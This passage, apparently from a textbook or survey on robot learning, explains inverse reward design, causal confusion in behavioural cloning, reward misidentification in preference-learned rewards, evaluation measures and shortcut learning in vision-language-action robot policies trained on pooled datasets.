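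Another option is to rebalance the training data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that had to pull a book from a shelf. If another book lay on top, the robot had to pull vertically to keep that book from falling; otherwise, it had to pull horizontally. In the demonstrations, a white background was correlated with the horizontal pull. Against that background, the trained policy often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. The researchers then estimated which demonstrations were causing the failures, identified the horizontal pulls in front of white, and rebalanced the data, which raised the success rate to 84%. Rebalancing only changes the proportions of existing demonstrations, so it can't break a perfect correlation.

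### Features that never varied in training

If a feature has the same value in every option a person compares, any weight on it fits the person's choices equally well. The smallest-norm solution sets the weight to zero, which amounts to assuming that the feature doesn't matter.

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) illustrate the danger with an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a mobile robot. The robot should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Alice tests the reward on maps without lava and doesn't think to penalise it. The robot then drives through lava on a new map because the shortest route crosses it.

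Their reply is to treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. They assume that she is more likely to write a reward the better the behaviour it produces on the training maps, judged by her true weights w:

P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(β · w·Φ̃),

where Φ̃ holds the average feature totals of the routes that the written reward produces in training. This is the Boltzmann model again, with possible written rewards as the options. No training route crosses lava, so the lava total is zero for every option and the lava weight drops out. The robot's belief about lava stays exactly where it started.

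Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot off the lava. Suppose each step costs 1 and the robot thinks −10, 0 and 10 equally likely as the weight on lava:

| Route | Lava weight −10 | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, one on lava | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| 8 steps, none on lava | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximises its average reward over the plausible weights crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it maximise its worst-case reward over a sample of those weights, which favours a detour around the lava.

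The worst case depends on the reference point from which the features are measured. If the robot measures everything relative to the lava route, that route scores 0 under every hypothesis. The detour then scores 6, −4 or −14, so the cautious robot crosses the lava. The researchers tried three reference points, and the average feature values from training worked best. Choosing the worst-case weights separately at each step also worked better than choosing them once for the whole route. A limited sample may not include a single set of weights that gives the worst case for every terrain.

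The method also handles features that agree in training but disagree in a new environment. In one test, two sensors both identified the terrain correctly on the training maps, but on a new map one sensor classified some cells as the target and the other classified them as grass. The robot could not tell which sensor the reward should depend on, so it went to a target on which both agreed. Likewise, if there were a large red box on the table, a cautious robot would choose it over either of the ambiguous ones.

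In a harder test, the robot had no lava indicator, only 50 raw measurements whose typical values depended on the terrain. It still avoided lava when the designer had fitted a reward directly to those measurements. It did worse when the designer had based the reward on the output of a classifier that could label terrain only as dirt, grass or target. That output is a non-linear transformation of the measurements, so the robot had to both find a linear reward that matched the behaviour and work out how uncertain to be about that reward.

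The researchers acknowledge that this caution also makes the robot avoid a pot of gold, for the same reason that it avoids lava. They suggest that the robot ask the designer about such cases. The method also needs a hypothesis close to the true reward, so it doesn't solve the problem of missing features. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), likewise assumes a reward that is linear in features specified beforehand.

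### Policies that copy actions

Spurious correlations also affect robots that don't learn a reward. In behavioural cloning, a robot learns a policy, a function from observations to actions, by predicting what an expert did in each recorded situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses as its main example a car with a dashboard light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. A policy whose input includes the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, and predicts the recorded braking well. On the road, when a pedestrian appears while the light is off, the policy doesn't brake, so the light stays off. A policy trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on the view of the road, and drives well.

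Testing on held-out demonstrations doesn't reveal the fault, because an expert is operating the brake in those recordings. Once the policy is driving, its own actions determine what it sees next, so the robot itself causes a distribution shift.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes an even simpler case, a car waiting at a red light. Suppose the expert brakes for 50 time steps and then accelerates for 50. A policy that repeats the previous action correctly predicts 98 of the 99 actions after the first, but the car never sets off when the policy drives it.

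To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues trained policies with the previous action as an extra input. They used MountainCar, in which a car rocks back and forth to climb a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and three Atari games, in which they drew the action on the screen as a number. Comparison policies had the same networks and demonstrations, but received random noise instead of the previous action or, in the Atari games, the unaltered screen. All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the comparison policies approached the expert's performance, while the policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match them or failed completely. In Pong, the extra input improved prediction but lowered the score in play.

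They also draw attention to results that Wang and colleagues had obtained in a realistic driving simulator, with and without the car's past positions as input:

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Adding history as an input improved the predictions but made the driving much worse. The Atari and control experiments isolate the cause better because the researchers knew exactly what they had added, whereas a car's past positions contain useful information as well as traces of past actions.

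### Choosing among masks

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose finding out which inputs the expert actually responds to. Statistical tests on the recordings may not be enough for this, so the robot has to experiment. A common test checks whether an input still helps to predict the action once the previous state and action are taken into account. In MountainCar, no input passed. Given the previous state and action, even the two real causes shared less than 0.02 bits of information with the expert's action, because the previous step already determined their values.

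Each candidate explanation is a mask G, a list of ones and zeros that keeps some inputs and switches off the rest. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ masks, over a billion for n = 30, so training a separate policy for each is impractical. The method works as follows:

1. Train one network on the demonstrations, with a new random mask each time. The network receives both the masked inputs and the mask, so it learns a policy for every mask at once.
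2. Pick a mask, run its policy and record the total reward of the run.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the reward from the mask. Each input gets a coefficient estimating how much it helps or harms.
4. Pick the next mask with a probability that rises exponentially with its predicted reward, and repeat. At the end, keep the most probable mask.

Suppose the car has two inputs, the road and the brake light. It scores 10 with the road alone, 2 with both, and 0 with the light alone or with neither. The regression gives the road a coefficient of 6 and the light a coefficient of −4, so the robot keeps the road and drops the light. Four runs are enough here. With 30 inputs, the regression estimates only 31 numbers, one per input and a constant, but it does not account for interactions between inputs.

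If an expert is available, the robot can ask what the expert would do instead of doing the trial runs. It asks about the states in which the policies for different masks disagree most, such as when a pedestrian is ahead and the brake light is off. It then favours the masks whose policies agree with the expert's answers.

In MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs identified the correct inputs, and within tens of runs performance was close to that of policies without the extra input. A method that compares whole trajectories with the expert's needed about 1,500 runs on Hopper. Querying the expert also worked in both tasks and took far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method that asks the expert about states the learner reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. In the Atari games, only the trial runs helped. De Haan and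 colleagues suggest this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for the score.

The method has two demanding requirements. First, each input must represent a separate aspect of the scene, or no mask can remove the irrelevant ones cleanly. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's inputs together by rotating them, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. For the games, they first trained another network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 roughly separate numbers. Second, trial runs require a score for each run. A game supplies one, but a household robot would need a person to judge its attempts, some of which might go wrong, for example by spilling the coffee.

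### Disputes and later remedies

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues dispute the causal diagnosis. Strictly, a confounder is a hidden common cause, but the policy in de Haan's experiments could observe all the relevant variables. With unlimited data covering every situation and a network able to represent the expert, plain cloning would learn the right policy. They attribute the errors to limited data or an unsuitable network, and argue that feedback makes them worse. If a policy errs on a fraction ε of the expert's states, its errors over T steps can grow as T²ε, because each mistake may lead to unfamiliar states. With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, that is 10 errors, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't compound.

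They also report that cloning gave reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different networks when they repeated experiments in which others had found it weak. In their benchmark runs with 25 demonstrations, cloning scored −107.8 in MountainCar against the expert's −99.6, and 3,258 in Hopper against 3,554. Their proposed remedy uses a simulator to find which states the learner visits and gives more weight to demonstrations from those states. Plain cloning already did so well on these benchmarks that the remedy had little room to improve on it.

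Much of this disagreement is about the word "causal". The brake light is an imperfect correlate of braking because it is off when a driver starts to brake. Enough data should therefore separate the two, as Spencer and colleagues argue. De Haan's finding that some policies needed many more demonstrations is compatible with that, but in practice the informative moments are rare.

Hidden causes are a separate problem, as Spencer and colleagues acknowledge. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) changes the brake-light example so that an unobserved road hazard causes both the braking and the light. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) constructs a one-step task, where errors can't compound and correcting for distribution shift doesn't help. Two policies affected by hidden confounding scored 0.721 and 0.688 in training conditions, close enough to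 the expert's 0.750 that the bias could be mistaken for noise.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid the trial runs. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, they choose which inputs to mask by varying the starting state of the demonstrations, without querying the expert or using rewards. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never removes an input that influences the expert. They tested it on two simple control tasks.

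Wen and colleagues use only recorded demonstrations, but assume that the previous action is the irrelevant feature the policy relies on. One network encodes the observations, and a second tries to recover the previous action from that encoding, given the current action. Training the encoder to make this recovery fail removes information about the previous action unless the current action also contains it. In Hopper, with velocities hidden, this raised the reward from 293 for plain cloning to 1,086, compared with 145 for De Haan's method and 1,780 for the expert. On a simulated humanoid, the new method reached 671 against the expert's 4,963, and the researchers had not yet found a significant improvement with images. More input isn't always harmful, since an extra frame of history helped plain cloning in five of their six tasks by supplying the missing velocities.

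More recent policies can instead rely too little on past actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared how well one action predicts the next in robots' and experts' behaviour. Older regression policies relied too heavily on past actions. Diffusion policies, which generate movements by gradually removing noise from random ones, relied on them far less than the experts did, yet their performance still dropped with a longer history. Training them to reconstruct past actions as well as predict future ones improved the results, although it preserves the information that Wen and colleagues remove. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) finds that longer histories are much less of a problem with a suitable architecture and enough data.

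*BPP* (2026) points out that long observation histories contain irrelevant patterns besides past actions, which can also become shortcuts. It uses a vision-language model to select a few meaningful frames for the policy. Removing a known shortcut may also lead the policy to use another. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of drone flight, the policy copied the last velocity command. When the researchers withheld the command, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead.

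## Learned rewards that score well in testing and fail in use

A policy that copies an expert's braking can pass every test on recorded driving and still fail on the road. Learned rewards have a similar weakness. Researchers usually test a reward learned from preferences on comparisons they kept out of training, and its test accuracy is the fraction it ranks correctly. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, made the first systematic study of rewards that do well on this test but produce bad behaviour when a robot optimises them. They call this reward misidentification. (In a related failure, goal misgeneralisation, the training reward is correct but the learned goal is not.)

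### Three simulated tasks

In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, an arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task comes with a reward written by its designers, which the researchers treated as the true reward. The procedure was as follows:

1. Train an expert policy on the true reward. Then make it act at random some of the time, from never to always, to produce trajectories that range from good to useless.
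2. Compare every pair of trajectories, and label the one with the higher true reward as preferred. The largest dataset had 324 trajectories, which gives 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 comparisons.
3. Fit a neural network to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model.
4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, for a million steps. The policy receives only the learned reward, but the researchers judge it by the true one.

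The network's inputs included all the information needed to work out the true reward. The test set consisted of 1,770 comparisons between 60 other trajectories. With the largest dataset, the results were:

| Task | Test accuracy | Success rate with the learned reward | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.013 | 0.970 |

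A policy can also fail because reinforcement learning didn't find the behaviour that scores best. To check for this, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both the policy trained on it and the policy trained on the true reward. In Reacher, the first policy, which usually failed, scored 45.0 and the second scored 3.4. The scores were 277 and 124 in Feeding, and 16.6 and 10.3 in Itch Scratching. The optimisation had therefore worked, and the fault was in the learned reward.

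More data helped in Feeding, where the success rate was only 0.057 with 780 comparisons, but made little difference to the success rate in the other two tasks. In Reacher, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, was an exception. With the largest dataset, the learned reward correctly gave the expert a much higher score than the new policy (816 against 191), so the new policy performed poorly mostly because reinforcement learning failed. The true reward in HalfCheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs.

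### How each robot went wrong

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. States with high joint velocity had a slightly higher true reward in the training data, so the network learned to add a little reward for velocity. When the arm spun, it moved so fast that the velocity reward outweighed the penalty for missing the target. The same learned reward had correctly ranked trajectories in which the arm only folded up below those in which it reached the target.

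In Feeding, the robot moved the spoon towards the person's head and sometimes behind it. Let d be the spoon's position along a line through the mouth, negative in front of the face, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. The true reward for distance is −|d|. In front of the face, −|d| equals d, so a network that has learned d makes no mistakes there. But at 3 units behind the mouth, the true value is −3 and the learned value is +3. Most of the training trajectories approached from the front, so the data contained little evidence to distinguish d from −|d|. Similarly, an arm carrying coffee could learn to keep to the left of the laptop, instead of away from it, if all its training paths passed on the left.

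In Itch Scratching, the network gave undue weight to the commands for two of the arm's joints. The robot turned the last section of its arm in a circle while trying to keep the tool near the itch. The learned reward also depended on a signed distance, as it did in Feeding.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

A small error can be almost invisible in testing and still decide what the robot does. Suppose the true reward is minus the distance to a target, and the learned reward is

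−distance + 0.05 × speed.

In the training data, distances range from 0 to 2 and speeds from 0 to 5. If both are spread evenly and are unrelated, the learned reward ranks 96% of pairs of states correctly. It can misrank a pair only when their distances differ by less than 0.25, the most that speed can add. But if the robot can reach a speed of 100, spinning 2 units from the target scores −2 + 5 = 3, while resting on the target scores 0.

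Test accuracy is an average over situations like those in the training data, but reinforcement learning searches for the highest score among all the situations the robot can reach. If the learned reward is the true reward plus an error, the robot can raise its score by increasing either term. In the example, the true reward can't go above zero, but the error keeps growing with speed. The robot therefore creates its own distribution shift by seeking states where the error is large and positive.

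One possible remedy is to penalise the robot for leaving the reward's training data. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish states and actions in that data from those the policy produced, and subtracted a penalty based on its output from the learned reward. They tried four penalty strengths, from 0.01 to 10, but none helped. Performance got even worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit errors in the classifier too. The classifier stayed fixed while the policy changed, and the researchers thought that other penalties might still work.

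They also tried collecting new preferences during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took 10 trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old trajectories, and continued training the reward and the policy. Test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly. They describe this experiment as preliminary. Later work has had more success with labels on a robot's own behaviour.

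### Distractors, noise and missing information

In Reacher, Tien and colleagues then removed the inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as joint angles and velocities. Performance improved greatly, and it fell almost linearly as they added these distractors back.

In Feeding, removing distractors didn't help. The main error involved the difference between the spoon and mouth positions, which the true reward depends on. The network had the right input but learned the wrong function of it. A mask can't correct this kind of error, because it would keep the position difference.

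Larger networks didn't reliably help either. Performance rose steadily with network size only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher with the same amount of data, it rose at first and then fell below its starting point. On the smallest datasets, larger networks tended to do worse.

The researchers also simulated people who make mistakes. One chose according to the Boltzmann model with β = 1, one gave less weight to earlier parts of a trajectory, one skipped pairs in which both trajectories were bad, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high, but the policies did much worse. The Boltzmann person mislabelled fewer than 3% of comparisons, but adding data from this person seemed to make performance worse. Combining these errors with distractors reduced performance much further. Some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others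 trained on less data with 98.5% accuracy.

Hiding relevant information did more damage. In Feeding, the researchers removed the inputs that tracked the food. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate was 0.040. With the food inputs, the success rate was 0.973, well above the 0.603 in the table, probably because this comparison used a larger network. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the food inputs were needed only for learning what the task was.

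The learned reward for Itch Scratching failed even with more data, larger networks, perfect preferences and no distractors. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since its last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network received all the measurements needed to check these conditions, but it didn't learn to combine them. Adding a single feature, "scratched", that indicates when all the conditions are met improved performance dramatically. This is strong evidence that teaching a robot features explicitly is valuable, although here the designers had to know which feature to add.

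### Inspecting a learned reward

Tien and colleagues used three diagnostic tools to find these explanations.

A saliency map is the gradient of the learned reward with respect to its inputs, so it shows how much the reward would change if each input increased slightly. For a linear reward the gradients are the weights, but for a neural network they can change from moment to moment. In Feeding, a correct reward's gradient would change sign as the spoon passes the mouth, but the learned reward's gradient stayed nearly constant.

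A gradient must also be multiplied by the range of its input to show how much that input can change the reward. In the example with speed and distance, speed has a gradient of only 0.05 but a range of 100, so it can change the reward by 5. Distance has a gradient of −1 and a range of 2, so it can change the reward by only 2. Saliency maps can expose an error like this without access to the true reward if a person knows how the reward should depend on each input.

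EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) measures the distance between two rewards. It first removes certain differences that don't affect which policy is best, and then computes √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of situations. A distance of 0 means that the rewards are equivalent on that set. The choice of situations can reverse the verdict, as it did when Tien and colleagues compared rewards in Feeding with the true reward:

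| Learned reward | Distance in the reward's training data | Distance in the situations met during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| From perfect preferences | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| From noisy preferences | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The noisy reward looks better in the first column and worse in the second. A larger network likewise reduced the distance from 0.233 to 0.210 on training data but increased it from 0.598 to 0.707 on situations met later. When the food was hidden, the distance was about 0.68 even on the training data, which by the formula corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.06. EPIC would therefore have revealed the fault before any reinforcement learning, but it requires the true reward, which a household robot doesn't have.

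The third tool measures how far optimisation moves the robot from its training data. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the states and actions in the training data from those the optimised policy produced. They used it to estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions and added the two estimates. In Feeding, hiding the food raised this total from 4.7 to 45.7. In Itch Scratching, adding the "scratched" feature lowered it from 15.6 to 8.6. The measure doesn't need the true reward, but computing it requires training a policy and running it. It is also an imperfect guide, since noisy preferences slightly reduced the divergence in Reacher with the largest dataset, and removing distractors from Feeding increased it from 4.7 to 7.0.

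### Measures that can mislead

In simulation, researchers know the true weights, so they can judge a learned reward in other ways. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) examines two common approaches. One compares the learned weights with the true weights, often by the cosine of the angle between them, called alignment. The other plans a trajectory with the learned weights and scores it with the true ones.

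In one example, a vehicle has to trade off path length against jerky movement. The user gives each a weight of 0.5. Estimate A has weights of 0.4 and 0.6, estimate B has 0.6 and 0.4, and both have an alignment of 0.98 with the user's weights. On one route, A's path earns 0.08 less reward than the best path, and B's earns 0.52 less. On a second route, with a different destination, A's path earns 0.17 less than the best path, and B's earns the same as the best. Alignment doesn't show which estimate is better on either route, and a test on the first route alone would favor A, which does worse on the second.

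Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that both measures can be arbitrarily misleading. Even if alignment is very close to 1, the loss of reward has no upper limit, and a high score in one environment doesn't guarantee a high score in another. They also drew random pairs of true and estimated weights for vehicle navigation, simulated driving and a robot arm serving drinks. The correlation between alignment and reward averaged only 0.41 to 0.45 across the three problems. The correlation between rewards in two environments averaged 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks. Because the estimates were random rather than learned, these figures don't show how often published results are wrong.

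Real users' weights are unknown, so studies with people often rely on predictive accuracy. Evidence on this measure from language models is mixed. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward's accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, of the measures it tested, accuracy on human preferences best predicted how highly people rated the final model. These results are compatible, since accuracy can predict performance better than the other measures tested and still predict it poorly.

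Accuracy is more informative when the misleading correlations in the training data don't hold in the test comparisons. Hwang and colleagues tested rewards this way on simulated manipulation tasks and reported a correlation of 0.924 between accuracy and policy success. But to build such a test, researchers need to suspect which correlation is spurious. For example, a test set in which the spoon always approaches from the front can't reveal that a reward depends on signed distance.

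For robots that learn from video, another popular measure checks whether the reward rises steadily through a recording of an expert. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, explain that a reward can track progress and still miss bad behaviour. In one of their videos, a robot that had been told to avoid a bowl lifts a lid and knocks it into the bowl. All three recent reward models they tested kept giving high rewards. Judged against human ratings of real robots, the models ranked 72–77% of pairs correctly for picking up and placing objects, but only 52–62% for using tools. Guessing would score 50%. Unlike the rewards in Tien's study, these models do badly even on the ranking test when the tasks are difficult.

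### A benchmark for reward confusion

Chen and colleagues made the problem easier to study with Confusing Minigrid, a set of six gridworld tasks with known spurious correlations. In three tasks, the robot has to reach a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples as the robot moves and settles when it stops. In the training trajectories that go straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success, so a reward for still water can look correct, but the robot can collect it by standing still anywhere. In two other tasks, the goal is usually in the same place during training, and in the last, the key the robot must fetch is usually yellow.

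Their remedy, Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC), sorts trajectories into a ranking instead of asking about unrelated pairs. It works in four steps:

1. Train a network that keeps a probability distribution over its own weights, so that it represents many possible rewards.
2. Choose the trajectory whose place in the ranking would reduce the uncertainty about the weights the most.
3. Ask the person to compare it with trajectories already in the ranking until its place is clear. The current reward estimate narrows the search, and equally good trajectories share a place.
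4. Derive its comparison with every other trajectory in the ranking. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

The ranking could hold up to 30 trajectories, which gives up to 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 comparisons. Even without the reward estimate, binary search can put 30 trajectories in order with at most 119 correct answers. Many of the derived comparisons add little information, but they require no further answers from the person.

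Chen and colleagues allowed each method the same number of questions, 300 for four of the tasks and 600 for the other two. IMPEC spent half or a third of its questions on sorting and the rest on random pairs. Over five runs, the average returns were:

| Task | Standard preference learning | IMPEC | p-value for the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.90 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.17 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
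| Lava | 8.70 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal position varies | 3.51 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | 10.60 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | 1.58 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

Only one p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence isn't particularly strong. The averages depended mainly on how often a method learned the spurious goal. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and standard learning failed six times (p = 0.082). Choosing pairs by information gain without a ranking also failed six times.

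Standard learning did improve with more data. It still sometimes failed with 900 comparisons, but with 1,500 its results were about as consistent as IMPEC's. Chen and colleagues call this ten times the data because IMPEC started with 150 random pairs. But IMPEC also asked 150 sorting questions, so the person would have to answer five times as many questions for standard learning. More data is likely to help in these tasks because the training set contains some counterexamples, such as keys that aren't yellow. In Tien's Feeding task, by contrast, very few trajectories showed what happens behind the head.

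IMPEC may also be sensitive to mistakes. One wrong answer can put a trajectory in the wrong place, and the method then derives further wrong comparisons from it. The experiments used fairly accurate simulated answers, so they don't show how well the method would work with real people.

### Later tests with human labels

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) is a more recent test that uses real people's preferences and a different kind of optimisation. The robot begins with a policy cloned from data. At each moment it generates 256 variations on the policy's planned actions, scores them with a learned reward and executes the first action of their weighted average. When the temperature setting is high, the plans count almost equally in the average, and when it is low, the robot follows the plan with the highest score. The robot plans with a perfect simulator, which makes it easier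 to attribute errors to the reward.

In one task, a simulated arm had to open a drawer. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of video clips without knowing which had the higher true reward, and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs that weren't ties. The arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs with the gentlest search, but failed in all 20 with harder search. Using 500 labels from both researchers worked no better.

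They also tested HalfCheetah, the exception in Tien's study, with 2,000 comparisons from crowd workers. These labels agreed with the true ranking only 73% of the time. Harder search with the learned reward lowered the true return from 480 to 262, whereas with the true reward it raised the return from 884 to 980. Tien's more favourable result relied on many more labels, all of them perfect. The Hopper result was less clear because harder search reduced the return even with the true reward.

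Bakshi and Bose also derive a limit on how much a planner can trust its reward. Suppose the planner considers N plans and gives plan i a weight of wᵢ, where a weight of 1 means that the plan counts the same as any other. Let s be the standard deviation of these weights, and let σ be the standard deviation of the reward's errors across the plans. Then

true gain ≥ predicted gain − σ·s,

where both gains are relative to choosing a plan at random. If the planner picks the best of 256 plans, one weight is 256 and the others are 0, so s is about 16. When scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 256 is typically about 2.8 standard deviations above the average. The planner can then guarantee a gain only if σ is less than about 18% of the spread of the scores. Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal σ, because the planner's own proposals may differ from the trajectories that people compared.

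The proposed remedy estimates σ from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own proposals and limits the search accordingly. On the drawer task and a similar plate-sliding task, it kept 86–94% of the cloned policy's return. It avoided the worst failures, but the robot would have done slightly better on these tasks without any search. It also can't detect a bias that the reward shares with the person who ranks the pairs. Of all the fixes tested, labelling the planner's own trajectories helped most. By contrast, Tien's preliminary experiment with new preferences failed, although the two studies used different tasks and optimisers.

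Better prediction doesn't necessarily lead to better behaviour either. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents a method that matched or outperformed four alternatives at learning preferences from few questions, but the resulting policies were only competitive with those from the other methods.

### What synthetic preferences leave out

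Tien's and Chen's studies both used synthetic preferences, as did most of the field at the time, according to *PrefCLM* (2024). A program labels each pair of trajectories by comparing their true rewards, so researchers can collect tens of thousands of labels and measure exactly how far a policy falls short. Synthetic preferences also make Tien's main result more convincing, because the learned rewards failed even though every label was correct.

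Synthetic preferences, which a program generates from a written reward function, can reflect everything a person wants only if that function already includes it. Their errors also tend to differ from people's. A program that reverses 10% of its answers at random is as likely to misjudge an obvious pair as a close one. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead models people whose errors depend on what they are comparing, such as people who make more mistakes when two trajectories look alike.

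It is hard to predict whether human labels will give better or worse results than synthetic ones. In Bakshi and Bose's drawer task, hard search still opened the drawer in 11 of 20 runs with 500 synthetic labels, but in none with 500 human labels. In the plate-sliding task, though, hard search did less damage with human labels than with synthetic ones.

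## Spurious correlations in robots trained on large datasets

Policies trained on large datasets can still rely on irrelevant features, even though more data may break correlations that hold throughout a small dataset. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) report this problem in policies trained on Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a widely used collection of over a million recorded episodes from separately collected sub-datasets. They trace much of the problem to the way such collections are put together.

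### Where a pretrained policy gets its features

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata et al., 2026) describes the design that most of these models share. Developers start with a vision-language model, a network that has already learned to relate pictures to text, and train it on robot demonstrations to predict the expert's actions. This is behavioural cloning on a larger scale. In some models the same network outputs the actions. In others, a separate network called the action expert takes the first network's internal values as input and produces the movements. Developers often then fine-tune the model on demonstrations of the tasks the robot will do.

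The features of such a policy are implicit. The network converts patches of the image and pieces of the instruction into lists of numbers, which it combines over many layers. Many of the features come from the earlier training on pictures and text, and can represent objects, colours, backgrounds and camera angles. Training on robot demonstrations then determines which of these features affect the arm's movements.

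*APT* (2026) explains why a policy trained this way can ignore its instructions. Let a be the action, v the image and ℓ the instruction. The lowest possible training loss is the entropy H(a|v, ℓ), the uncertainty about the action that remains once the image and instruction are known. Without the instruction, it is H(a|v). The gap between the two satisfies

H(a|v) − H(a|v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ|v),

so ignoring the instruction costs at most the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If there are two possible instructions and the image always indicates one of them with 99% certainty, that uncertainty is 0.08 bits. The policy can therefore fit the demonstrations almost perfectly without reading anything. *APT* argues that training tends towards this image-only solution because it is simpler, although the inequality itself shows only that the solution is nearly as good.

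### Two laboratories, two benches

Suppose laboratory A records all its demonstrations on a dark bench, with the instruction "put the cup on the shelf". Laboratory B records on a white bench, with the instruction "put the cup in the sink". Neither dataset contains a correlation between bench and task, because neither varies within a laboratory. In the combined dataset, the bench predicts the task perfectly. If a user with a dark bench asks the robot to put the cup in the sink, a policy that relies on the bench puts it on the shelf.

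Xing and colleagues measure this dependence by mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. They divide it by the average entropy of the two variables, so that 0 means independence and 1 means that each determines the other. If the laboratories contribute equally, share no tasks or backgrounds, and vary the two independently, the result is

normalised mutual information = 4 / (C + 4),

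where C adds up the entropies of the tasks and backgrounds within each laboratory. The table applies the measure to three versions of the example. In the last one, both laboratories also record "put the cup in the bin", as often as their own task.

| Combined dataset | Mutual information | Normalised | Tasks a policy could get right from the bench alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task and one bench per laboratory | 1 bit | 1 | 100% |
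| Two tasks and two benches per laboratory | 1 bit | 0.5 | 50% |
| One bench and one task per laboratory, plus the shared task | 0.5 bits | 0.4 | 50% |

The second row shows a limit of the formula. Variety within each laboratory halves the normalised figure, but the bench still reveals which laboratory a recording came from, which is 1 bit of information. The policy must use the instruction to choose between a laboratory's two tasks, but no recording shows one laboratory's task on the other's benches. The shared task reduces the mutual information itself, though the shortcut "go to the bin if told to, and otherwise go by the bench" still fits all the data.

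OXE resembles the first two rows more than the third. Of its 182,158 tasks, only 165 appear in more than one sub-dataset. Images from different sub-datasets form separate clusters, and each sub-dataset has far less visual variety than the collections used to train vision models. The instructions differ less between sub-datasets than the images do. Xing and colleagues suspect that this makes policies more likely to rely on spurious correlations, because networks tend to learn from whichever feature differs more, just as redness gained weight in the earlier example when its scale was larger. They instructed three policies trained on OXE to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another.

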